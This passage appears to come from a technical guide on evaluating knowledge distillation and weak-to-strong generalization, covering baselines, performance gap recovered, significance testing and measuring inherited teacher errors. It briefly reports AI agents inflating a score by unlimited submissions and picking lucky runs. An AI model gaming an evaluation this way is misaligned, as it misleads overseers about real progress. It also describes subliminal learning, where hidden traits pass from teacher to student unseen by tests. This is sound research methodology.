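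The same care applies to settings such as λ. Yang and colleagues chose 1.25 after comparing several values on the same competitions they used for their first results, so the student's two-point lead over the teacher in that experiment is a little less certain. They kept the value fixed for their later experiments.

It also helps to record results for each type of task, because the average can rise while the student loses a skill, as the Gemma student did with lamps. A developer who notices this in time can keep an earlier checkpoint for those tasks or protect the successful choices during training.

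## Which baselines a claim of improvement has to beat

Suppose a student scores 66 on a test and its teacher scores 60. Distillation may have caused the gap, but the student may also have scored this well before distillation, or the developers may have run the teacher with poor settings. The table lists the comparisons that rule out such alternative explanations, in the order to run them. The first three need no training, so they take little compute.

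| Order | Compare the new student with | If it doesn't win, the likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same student before training | Training added nothing, or did harm |
| 2 | The same untrained student, well prompted | The student only needed clearer instructions or a few examples |
| 3 | The teacher at its best settings | The teacher's original score was too low |
| 4 | A behaviour-cloned copy trained on the same data | Plain imitation works as well as the new method |
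| 5 | The student trained on the extra data or rewards, without the teacher | The teacher was unnecessary |
| 6 | The ceiling model | None needed, since this comparison measures how much room is left |

### Comparisons that need no training

Distillation can leave a student worse than it started. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, studied a setup in which the teacher is a copy of the student that can also see the solution to each problem. They trained five models that reason at length before answering, and tested them on three sets of 30 competition problems. All five finished 0.8 to 6.4 points below their starting scores. The smallest model fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. When it learned from a larger teacher instead, it reached 39.2% if the teacher couldn't see the solutions and 35.0% if it could.

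The result also depended on the token limit for each answer. With a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones or better. With limits of 32,768 tokens and above, they only matched the untrained models or did worse, and their answers were much shorter. A developer who tested only with the low limits could have reported an improvement. The comparison should therefore give the untrained student the limit it would have in real use, and preferably test several limits.

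A model may also score badly before fine-tuning because its prompt doesn't make the task clear, which a better prompt can fix. Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven language tasks. On many of them, prompting the largest models with five correctly labeled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels. On chess puzzles, some students trained by much weaker teachers did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. The pretraining data included many chess games, which made that baseline hard to beat.

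The baseline prompt has to be a serious attempt to get good answers from the model. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 2 70B did much worse on mathematics problems with no examples in its prompt than with a weaker model's solutions as examples. Almost any training would look like an improvement over the prompt without examples.

The developer should take the same care with the teacher. If the teacher samples its actions, the developer should also test it always taking its most probable action. The developer could also take a majority vote over several attempts. Suppose the teacher that scores 60 is answering yes-or-no questions, and each attempt at each question has an independent 60% chance of being right. A majority of five attempts is then right about 68% of the time, which beats the student's 66. If the teacher instead always gets the same 60% of questions right, voting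 changes nothing. Both cases give a score of 60, so the developer has to run the vote to find out whether it helps.

The student should be tested with whatever the teacher is given. Five attempts take five times as much compute as one, and a small student may be able to make ten attempts with the compute its teacher uses for one, so the models should be compared both with one attempt each and with equal compute. The models can rank differently in the two comparisons, and which one matters more depends on whether the developer is short of compute or wants the best possible answer. *CritICL* (2026), which presents a way for a small model to guide a larger one without training it, reports the number of attempts alongside accuracy. Its method needs one attempt from the large model, while two competing methods need five.

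### Comparisons that need another training run

A behaviour-cloned baseline shows how well plain imitation would have done. It should get as much tuning as the new method, but developers tend to spend more time on their own method. Kumar and colleagues describe one research group that reported offline reinforcement learning beating cloning even on expert data, and another that reported better results for cloning. It is unclear whether the results differed only because the groups tuned their methods differently. If the data include rewards, a second clone that uses them in a simple way, such as copying only the best episodes, is harder to beat and still takes little effort to train.

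The student trained without the teacher is easy to forget when there are no extra recordings or rewards. But if the teacher learned from a small set of correct labels, the student can learn from the same set. Dong and colleagues train another copy of the student that way and calculate an outperforming ratio:

outperforming ratio = error of the directly trained student / error of the distilled student.

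A ratio above 1 means that distilling from the teacher was worthwhile. Suppose the teacher's error is 0.20, the distilled student's is 0.15 and the directly trained student's is 0.12. The distilled student has beaten its teacher, but the ratio is 0.12/0.15 = 0.8, so the developer would have done better to train the student directly, which would also have avoided the work of labeling data with the teacher.

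Whether a distilled student beats a directly trained one can depend on the number of correct labels. In one of Dong and colleagues' simulations, where teacher and student relied on mostly different features, the distilled student beat both its teacher and the directly trained student when the labeled set was of moderate size. As the set grew, the directly trained student overtook the distilled one. The comparison should therefore use as many correct labels as the developer has.

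### Dividing the credit between teacher and data

When a student has both a teacher and extra data, four versions of it are enough to see what each contributed. Suppose the teacher scores 60 and the students score as follows:

| | No extra data | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher guidance | 40 | 55 |
| Teacher guidance | 58 | 66 |

Guidance alone adds 18 points to the untrained student's score, and the extra data alone add 15. If these gains were additive, the student with both would score 73. It scores 66, so the gains overlap by seven points. The student could therefore have learned from the data some of what it learned from the teacher.

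Because the effects of guidance and data overlap, no single split of the 26-point total gain is correct. Guidance adds 18 points without the data but only 11 with it. The data adds 15 points without guidance and 8 with it. Averaging the two figures for each gives 14.5 points for guidance and 11.5 for the data, which add up to 26, but this is a convention for sharing credit, and the ranges are more informative.

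The student was six points ahead of the teacher when it had both the teacher's guidance and the data. With guidance alone it was two points behind, and with the data alone it was five points behind. In this experiment, the student needed both to surpass the teacher, so it would be misleading to credit the lead to either one alone.

All this assumes the trained students had equal training. If the student with both ingredients had twice as many updates as the one with guidance alone, some of its eight-point advantage may come from the extra updates. The simplest fix is to train the other two for just as long.

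Another baseline is a behaviour-cloned copy trained on all of the data, the teacher's and the extra recordings together. If this clone scores 65, the student with both ingredients still beats its teacher by six points, and the extra data still look useful. But the clone beats the teacher by five, which can happen when, for example, the recordings come from several agents that make different mistakes. The new method therefore adds only one point over cloning the same data, and that point may be luck. If its developers had attributed the student's success to its use of rewards, they would have to withdraw that explanation, but not the claim that the student beat its teacher.

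If the clone had scored 57, the results would have supported a claim of improvement, because the new method would have beaten plain imitation by nine points using the same data.

### Performance gap recovered

The ceiling model turns a student's lead over its teacher into a fraction of the lead that was available. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

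Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it matches the ceiling model, which is the same model trained on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 0.70, the student's 0.80 and the ceiling model's 0.90, the student has gained 0.10 out of a possible 0.20, so PGR is 0.5. The next table shows how other scores can make PGR misleading.

| Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR | What happened |
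|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.5 | A gain of ten points |
| 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.5 | A gain of one point, possibly noise |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.90 | −0.25 | The student is worse than its teacher |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | The first student again, with a weaker ceiling model |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.0 | The student is worse than both |

In the second row, the student gained one point, which is ten extra correct answers on a test of 1,000 questions. If the student's true accuracy were one point lower or higher, PGR would be 0 or 1, respectively. The same error in the first row would move PGR only to 0.45 or 0.55. PGR is therefore least reliable when the teacher's accuracy is close to the ceiling's. Averaging PGR over many tasks doesn't solve this, because a few tasks with tiny gaps can dominate the average.

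On a small test, a student can appear to beat the ceiling model when it hasn't. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports results for one method on 500 mathematics problems, where the teacher scored 11.4%, the student 21.2% and the ceiling model 19.6%. PGR was 119.5%, which would suggest that the student had learned more from flawed labels than it could have from correct ones. But the student's lead over the ceiling model was only eight problems. On 5,000 problems, the student scored slightly below the ceiling model and PGR was 98.5%, so the method still worked very well but showed no sign of passing the ceiling.

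In the last and most misleading row of the table, the student is ten points worse than its teacher, yet PGR is 2 because the numerator and denominator are both negative. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid whenever the teacher outperforms the ceiling model. PGR is therefore unsuitable for most compression, where the ceiling model usually performs worse than the teacher.

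A weak ceiling model can also inflate PGR, as the fourth row shows. The student is the same as in the first row, but PGR rises from 0.5 to 0.83 because the ceiling model was trained badly. The name "ceiling" is also misleading, since a student can beat it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) describes ScienceWorld experiments in which students trained on a weaker model's attempts, including failed ones, beat a ceiling model trained on expert recordings. The students and the ceiling model were trained with different methods, so the result may reflect the methods as much as the labels. If a student gets a special training step, the ceiling model should get it too.

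Even a well-trained ceiling model can underestimate what a student could achieve, because the teacher may know things the ceiling model doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, averaged results over 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The untrained student scored 75.1%, the teacher 79.2%, the trained student 82.5% and the ceiling model 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 0.46. But on questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the trained student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had learned some things from its teacher that the ceiling model missed. If the ceiling includes every question that either model got right, the ceiling rises to 89.2% and PGR falls to 0.33. This higher ceiling is a generous limit, because reaching it would require knowing which of the two models to trust on each question.

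PGR also leaves out the untrained student's score. The first student in the table looks like a success with a PGR of 0.5, but if a good prompt alone had raised the untrained student's score to 0.85, training would have lowered it by five points. The plain scores of all the models should always appear next to PGR.

### The OpenAI experiments

Burns and colleagues introduced PGR and the three-model design that most later studies have used. They split each dataset in half and trained a small pretrained model, the teacher, on the correct labels in one half. The teacher then labeled the other half, and a larger model learned from those labels. A second copy of the larger model learned from correct labels and served as the ceiling. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

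The researchers used three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions, which they converted from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. The third was reward modeling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task was the closest to the problem of supervising capable AI.

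Students beat their teachers in nearly all cases, but the gains varied a lot. On the language tasks, plain training on the teacher's labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was far smaller than the student, and often more than half with the largest students. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given chess teacher, larger students recovered less. In reward modeling, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

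On the language tasks, adding a confidence loss to training raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It helped little or did slight harm when the models were closer in size. The confidence loss mixes the teacher's label with the student's own answer, rounded to a firm yes or no, so the student can keep its answer when the teacher disagrees. For the largest students, the weight on their own answers grew to 75% early in training.

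The confidence loss also gave the student information that plain training did not. The researchers set the threshold for a "yes" so that half of each batch counted as yes, which matched the true proportion because they had balanced the datasets. They found that this balancing made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. A strict comparison would give the plain student the same information.

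In chess, the researchers instead got better results by training a series of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels. In reward modeling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

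PGR also depended on the choice of checkpoint. On the language tasks, using the correct labels to pick the best checkpoint would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training. The researchers called this cheating and used it only to show how much students were overfitting to their teachers' mistakes. They consulted correct labels while developing their methods, but kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

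"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also includes an image-classification experiment that shows why PGR shouldn't be used to rank students with different ceilings. The teacher, an older network called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2% with a ceiling of 74.9%. The second student was more accurate and gained almost twice as much over the teacher, but its PGR was only 42%, compared with 58% for the first.

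### What later studies found

The basic result has held up with other models. The research group EleutherAI used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion, and PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. On four others, every model was almost perfect. On average, students also outperformed their teachers in Goel and colleagues' experiments. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* extends the finding to tasks that take many steps, where students trained on a weak model's attempts consistently outperformed that model.

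Large gaps between teacher and student remain a problem. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) repeated the image experiment with AlexNet teachers trained for different lengths of time. PGR was high when the teacher was close to the student's ceiling and fell steadily as the teacher got worse. This matches the chess results but not those on language tasks, where larger students recovered more. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* also compared several teachers and found no meaningful pattern in PGR.

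The confidence loss has been less convincing at small scale. EleutherAI found that it beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1% of the time. But tests that accounted for the size of each difference gave probabilities of 13.5% and 7.9%, which suggests that the confidence loss did worse by relatively large margins on the other five datasets. EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for a typical benefit was weak. This is consistent with the OpenAI result, in which the confidence loss also had little effect for models of about these sizes.

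Careful tuning of existing methods doesn't guarantee a high PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned four earlier methods and tried a highly optimized prompt, using a small and a medium-sized Qwen model to judge chatbot replies, mathematics solutions and computer programs. Most of these baselines had a PGR of about 0.2. On chatbot replies, two researchers spent seven days tuning them and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best.

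A team of AI agents then reached a PGR of 0.97 on the same task within five days. The agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, which let them pick lucky training runs, among other tricks. Of the two methods the researchers tried on new tasks, one worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other worked only on mathematics. When the researchers adapted one of the agents' best methods to a production-scale Claude model, the gain was half a point, within the range of chance. The agents' high PGR was therefore partly specific to the models and data they used.

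### Whether the difference is larger than chance

The student and the teacher should answer the same questions, and the developer should save every answer instead of just the totals. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the student is right and the teacher wrong 120 times, and the reverse happens 80 times. The student's gain is 40 questions, or four points. Its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is

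√(won + lost − (won − lost)²/n) / n,

where n is the number of questions. Here that is √(200 − 1.6)/1,000, or about 1.4 points. The gain is 2.8 times its standard error, and a 95% interval for the true gain runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 points.

Now suppose we have only the totals, 640 correct answers for the student and 600 for the teacher. Treating these as two separate samples gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for the difference, so the 95% interval includes zero. The same answers now look inconclusive because this comparison ignores that both models got mostly the same questions wrong.

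Detecting a small gain takes a large test, even with pairing. In the earlier example, the student scored 66 and the clone 65. If they differed on 10% of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be one point, as large as the student's lead. Halving that error would take about 4,000 questions.

Kaur and colleagues ran 16 attempts at each of 90 problems, but these 1,440 attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks the key idea for a problem may fail all 16. They therefore calculated their uncertainty by problem, using a paired bootstrap. This method draws a new set of problems at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the two models on that set. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the difference depends on which problems happened to be in the test.

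Repeating a test does not help estimate the uncertainty in a model's score if the model always picks its most probable token, because it will normally give the same answers each time. *CritICL* instead resamples the test questions, and it makes paired comparisons with the strongest baseline on each test. Beating a weak baseline would be little evidence of improvement, however small the standard error.

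These calculations describe one trained student. Checking whether the method would work again with a different random seed, which controls choices such as the order of the training examples, takes several training runs. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports three runs of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical reasoning. Across runs, the final scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), but 1.3 points on the much smaller AIME competition and 1.6 on a test of following instructions.

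With only three runs, the usual small-sample formula gives a 95% interval around the average of about ±0.5 points for MATH500 and ±3.2 points for AIME. A two-point improvement would therefore be convincing on MATH500 but not on AIME. The developer should also train the clone and the other baselines with several seeds, and report the average over all runs, not the best one. If the claim is about a training method rather than one particular teacher, it also helps to repeat the experiment with different teachers.

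Policies that act over many steps should be compared from the same starting states, just as models that answer questions should be compared on the same questions. Otherwise one household robot might find the lettuce on the counter while another has to search for it. If the simulator has random events, both policies should also face the same ones where possible. This helps less in long episodes, because the first different action can lead to completely different situations.

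Such tests often have too few episodes. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time has a standard error of about 6.5 points over 50 episodes. The difference between two such policies has a standard error of about nine points if their results are independent, so even a ten-point lead would be weak evidence that one is better. With 1,000 episodes each, the standard error of the difference falls to about two points. These episodes should start from many different states, because a result from only a few starting states may hold only for those states.

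## How to measure what the student has copied

A student can beat its teacher while repeating most of the teacher's mistakes. To measure how many it has copied, a developer needs both models' answers to the same questions, along with the correct answers. The overall rate of agreement between the two models isn't enough, because it combines the correct answers they share with the mistakes they share.

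### Splitting agreement by whether the teacher was right

Take a test of yes-or-no questions on which the teacher is right 70% of the time, and two students trained on that teacher's labels.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement where the teacher is right | 95% | 90% |
| Agreement where the teacher is wrong | 60% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 84% |
| Overall agreement | 84.5% | 72% |

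Student A is much like the student in the earlier yes-or-no example. On 100 questions, it corrects 12 of the teacher's 30 errors and repeats the other 18. Student B keeps 63 of the teacher's correct answers and corrects 21 errors, for a total of 84 correct answers. It repeats only 9 errors, so it agrees with the teacher on 72 questions. Both students beat the teacher, but A repeats most of the teacher's errors. A developer who treated high agreement as a sign of good distillation would pick A, even though B is more accurate.

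On yes-or-no tests, anyone can recover the split from published totals. If t is the teacher's accuracy and e is the share of its errors that the student repeats, then

overall agreement − student accuracy = (1 − t)(2e − 1).

If agreement is higher than the student's own accuracy, the student therefore repeats more than half of the teacher's errors. This is true of A (84.5 agreement against 78.5 accuracy) but not of B (72 against 84). Agreement above the teacher's accuracy is much weaker evidence of copying. B's agreement of 72 is above the teacher's accuracy of 70, which proves only that the two share at least two wrong answers per hundred.

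When questions have more than two options, a student that doesn't repeat the teacher's wrong answer may still be wrong. The developer should therefore count separately how often the student repeats the teacher's wrong answer, gives a different wrong answer, or answers correctly, because only the repeats can be copying. A teacher that is 70% accurate makes only 60 errors on a 200-question test, so a measured repeat rate of 60% would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

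Numerical outputs, such as house prices, almost never agree exactly. What matters there is whether the student departs from the teacher in the direction of the truth. With squared errors, the first step in the proof of the misfit theorem can be rewritten as

student error = teacher error + misfit − 2E[(truth − teacher)(student − teacher)],

where E is the average over inputs. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* uses an equivalent split. If the student's departures have nothing to do with the teacher's errors, the last term is zero and the student is worse than its teacher by the whole misfit.

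### Allowing for hard questions

Models share many errors without any copying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against one third by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

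*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent benchmark, found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. So a student that repeats 60% of its teacher's errors may not have copied any of them.

The ceiling model never saw the teacher's answers, so if it makes some of the same errors, the cause must be something else, such as a misleading question, shared pretraining data or a mistake in the answer key. Subtracting its rate of shared errors from each student's gives the student's excess. If the ceiling model makes 20% of the teacher's errors, student A's excess is 40 percentage points, or 12 of the 30 errors, and student B's is 10 points, or 3 errors.

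This excess is still too generous a count. Training on flawed labels makes a student less competent overall, and on a yes-or-no question every extra mistake the student makes where the teacher is wrong matches the teacher's answer. A second control deals with this. Train the same student on labels from a different teacher of equal accuracy, and count how often it repeats the *first* teacher's errors. If it repeats 45% of them, A's 60% divides into three parts:

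- 20 points that even the ceiling model shares
- 25 points that come from learning from any teacher of this quality
- 15 points that are specific to A's own teacher

The last figure can be too low. If the two teachers make many of the same mistakes, as related models do, the second student learns those mistakes from its own teacher, and the subtraction removes them from the estimate. The amount A copied then lies between 15 and 40 points. Using a second teacher from a different model family, trained on different data, narrows the range.

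Stanton and colleagues applied this second control to overall agreement. They distilled image classifiers from a group of five networks, and trained other students in the same way from an independent group. The independent students often agreed with the first group nearly as much as its own students did. In those cases, most of the agreement arose because the students and the networks were all good classifiers. Someone who compared the first group only with its own students would have credited that agreement to distillation.

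Goel and colleagues published figures that allow a check of the first kind. On yes-or-no questions that the ceiling model got right and the teacher got wrong, their students were right 71.9% of the time, and so repeated the teacher's error on the other 28.1%, even though the same model could have learned to answer correctly. Some of these errors would come from ordinary variation between training runs, since a second ceiling model would not get exactly the same questions right.

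Comparing a student with several candidate teachers also helps when there is no answer key. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) looks for each candidate's characteristic grammatical patterns in the student's answers. In controlled tests, students reproduced their own teacher's patterns more than those of the other candidates, even after the researchers removed formatting marks that would have identified the teacher. This is good evidence of where a student's style came from, but a student can pick up a teacher's style without its errors.

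### Adjusting agreement for chance

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel and colleagues designed a similarity measure, CAPA, that subtracts this expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For two models with accuracies t and s on questions with k options,

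chance agreement = t·s + (1 − t)(1 − s)/(k − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means that they always agree. For student A and its teacher, chance agreement is 61.4%, so the similarity is (0.845 − 0.614)/0.386, or about 0.60. For student B, the similarity is about 0.23.

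The full version of CAPA uses the models' probabilities. If one model gives "yes" 51% and the other gives it 49%, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA therefore computes how often the two would match if each sampled its answer. It also replaces t and s with the average probability each model gives to the correct option.

Goel and colleagues also measured the similarity between teacher and student *before* training. Students that were less similar to their teachers improved more (a correlation of −0.85), but much of this reflected the difference in accuracy between the two models. After adjusting for that difference, the correlation was −0.35, which is still unlikely to be chance but is too weak to predict any single result. This finding supports checking a teacher's similarity to the student as well as its accuracy.

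The correction for chance assumes that unrelated models make their errors on random questions, but they tend to fail on the same hard ones. Two models can therefore have a similarity well above zero even if neither learned from the other, so the ceiling model is still necessary.

### Students that fail to match their teacher

Researchers use the term fidelity for how closely a student matches its teacher, to distinguish it from accuracy. Fidelity can be low even when the student is large enough to match its teacher perfectly. Stanton and colleagues distilled ResNet-20, a small image classifier, into a student with exactly the same design, and the student agreed with its teacher on only about 77% of test images.

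The student didn't match the teacher on the images it was trained on either. Agreement there was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000, and a different training algorithm gave a worse match. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights made no difference. But mixing enough of the teacher's final weights into the student's starting weights raised agreement to nearly 100%, which shows that the student could match the teacher but ordinary training from a distant starting point didn't find that solution.

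A student may avoid some of its teacher's errors just because training is imperfect. This isn't reliable, since a small classifier of handwritten digits reached over 99% agreement with its teacher when it had enough examples.

Whether higher fidelity should be expected to go with better or worse performance depends on whether the teacher's answers are better than what the student would have produced without them. Stanton and colleagues used a group of three networks as the teacher. The group was much more accurate than a single network, and students that matched it more closely tended to be more accurate. With language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only weak correlations between fidelity and performance, and on two sets of arithmetic problems higher agreement went with worse performance.

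### What the OpenAI experiments found

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students given plain training repeated some of their teachers' errors on every kind of task, but larger students repeated fewer. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels it is trained on. They suggested that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited training data. The trend may also partly reflect the greater accuracy of larger models. On a yes-or-no question, a student that doesn't repeat the teacher's error has answered correctly, which larger models would do more often after any reasonable training, and Burns and colleagues did not subtract the errors that each ceiling model shared with the teacher.

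The timing of the errors is clearer evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Each label was still new to the student, so it must have been learning a pattern in the teacher's errors rather than memorizing individual labels.

The researchers then changed the errors while keeping the teacher's accuracy fixed. In the simplest version, teacher and student were both linear classifiers that used the internal features of a language model to judge answers to science questions. They compared three kinds of labels:

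- **Easy to imitate.** The teacher used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its every answer. The student barely improved on the teacher, and agreement was well above the teacher's accuracy.
- **Impossible to imitate.** The researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the teacher's. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
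- **Mixed.** They added random flips to the labels of a teacher that the student could imitate. The student recovered to about that teacher's original accuracy and stopped there.

In the mixed case, the student removed the noise and kept the systematic errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) similarly describes a student as inheriting the errors it can represent and possibly filtering out the rest.

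Fine-tuned language models behaved similarly. When the researchers used a simple rule and put all the errors on the longest questions, students learned those errors much faster than a real teacher's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, every question ended with a sentence stating the teacher's answer, so the student could imitate the teacher just by reading it. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. Burns and colleagues considered this a serious limitation of their main experiments, because future models may be very good at imitating humans.

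### Training the student to disagree

The confidence loss was their main remedy. Its training target is

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student leans towards "no", which is rounded to 0. At the start of training α is 0, so the target is 0.8 and the student moves towards the teacher. For the largest students, α rises to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, and the target falls to 0.2. Even a completely certain teacher would raise that target only to 0.25, which still favours the student's answer. For smaller students α stops at 0.5, so a completely certain teacher produces a target of 0.5, which favours neither answer.

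This reduced agreement mainly on questions that the teacher got wrong, where less agreement is better. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement dropped below the student's accuracy, so those students repeated fewer than half of the teacher's errors. It also mattered less when training stopped. For students much larger than their teachers, choosing the stopping time with correct labels instead of the teacher's raised PGR by only about 5 points, compared with about 15 under plain training.

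But the method reinforces the student's current predictions, including any errors the student has already adopted or had from the start. When the questions contained the teacher's answers, average PGR with the confidence loss was only 0.046 (with an uncertainty of more than twice that), compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

Several other ways to discourage imitation brought no significant improvement, including stronger penalties on the weights, randomly switching off parts of the network, and training only a small add-on to the model. Adding random noise to the teacher's labels made students imitate them less well, especially early in training, but the students ended up no more accurate. Reducing copying is therefore not a sufficient goal, and developers should report both copying and accuracy.

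### Measuring copying in policies

For a policy that acts over many steps, the closest equivalent to the teacher's wrong answers is the set of tasks that the teacher fails. If the teacher's actions are partly random, one run per task can't identify this set reliably. If a teacher completes each task with probability 0.5 and is tested once per task, an exact copy would complete about half of the tasks that the teacher failed, and would seem to have learned to solve them. The developer should run the teacher several times to sort the tasks, then run it again on the failed ones and compare the student with those new runs. In the household experiments of Zhong and colleagues, the Gemma student's success rate peaked at 57.4%, compared with 4.7% for its teacher on the same tasks, so few of them can be tasks that the teacher often completes.

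A student's success rate may not reveal that it is still copying the teacher. A more sensitive measure, used by Zhong and colleagues, is the probability the student assigns to successful actions to which the teacher assigns low probability. If the student's probability falls towards the teacher's, imitation is making the student less likely to choose actions that worked. Tracking the student's probability for actions the teacher favours as well helps distinguish this from a general loss of confidence, which would lower both.

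On-policy distillation passes on errors more selectively. *ErrOPD* (2026) studied a teacher with a known error and students that made the same error at different rates before training. Qwen students that initially made it in at least 0.11% of samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 training steps. Students that never made the error didn't acquire it, and the threshold lay between 0.05% and 0.11%. The teacher can't reward an action the student never takes. To check for such an error before training, a developer needs about 2,700 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs 0.11% of the time.

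A student can also copy an error from its teacher along with a correction. In another of these tests, a student often continued past the end of a list but never stopped too early, while its teacher sometimes did stop too early. After distillation, the student no longer continued past the end, but it had begun to stop too early. A teacher without that error corrected the student's original fault just as completely and introduced no new one, which makes the comparison a clean example of the second-teacher control.

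Similar behaviour is a poor substitute for these measures. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a programming agent with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the student had inherited all of the teacher's action types. But the student's successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. This small difference gives little reason to think that acting like the teacher made attempts succeed.

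### Copying that test scores miss

Some copying doesn't affect the score. A diffusion image generator turns random noise into a picture over many steps, and distillation can train a student to do this in one step. In a common method, the student's pictures as a whole must resemble the teacher's, but a given piece of noise doesn't have to become the same picture it would with the teacher. The student could shuffle which noise becomes which picture without affecting its training loss.

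Li, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, found that students often keep the teacher's pairs anyway. They measured the average squared distance between the pictures that teacher and student made from the same noise, divided it by the smallest average any re-pairing could achieve, and subtracted 1. A result of 0 means the student's pairing is as close to the teacher's as possible. The result was 0.04 for handwritten digits, where the student had copied almost perfectly, and 8.55 for points on a two-dimensional chessboard pattern, where the student had rearranged the pairs.

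Both students started from their teachers' weights, so that alone can't explain the difference. The researchers also ruled out memorized training images and extra loss terms as explanations. They conjecture that a student can't rearrange complicated, high-dimensional data much without worsening the overall match. Keeping the pairs may be harmless, but it shows that a student can copy something its training objective doesn't measure.

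Language models can pass on unwanted traits in this way. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then answers "cat" more often than before. Testing how well the student continues lists of numbers would not reveal this change.

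The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The trait transferred most strongly with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only when training was restricted to such add-ons. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test used the same standing instructions as training, but 12.9% when the test had none, compared with 8.9% before training.

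*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect under full training too, in a much smaller model and with a different training algorithm. The effect also passed between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and designs, though far more weakly. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, typically by 35 points. Between two different model families, the share was 14% and the typical increase was 2.5 points. On-policy distillation also passed on preferences, in fewer training steps. It is therefore too early to treat full training, or a teacher from another family, as a guarantee against hidden traits.

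Their use of control students is worth imitating. Each control student was trained with the same settings, but on numbers the same model wrote without the planted preference. Only the difference between the control student and the student of the model with the preference counted as transfer. Without such a control, a developer could mistake a side effect of training on numbers for something the teacher passed on. The test should also use the prompts the student saw in training, since other prompts can hide the trait.

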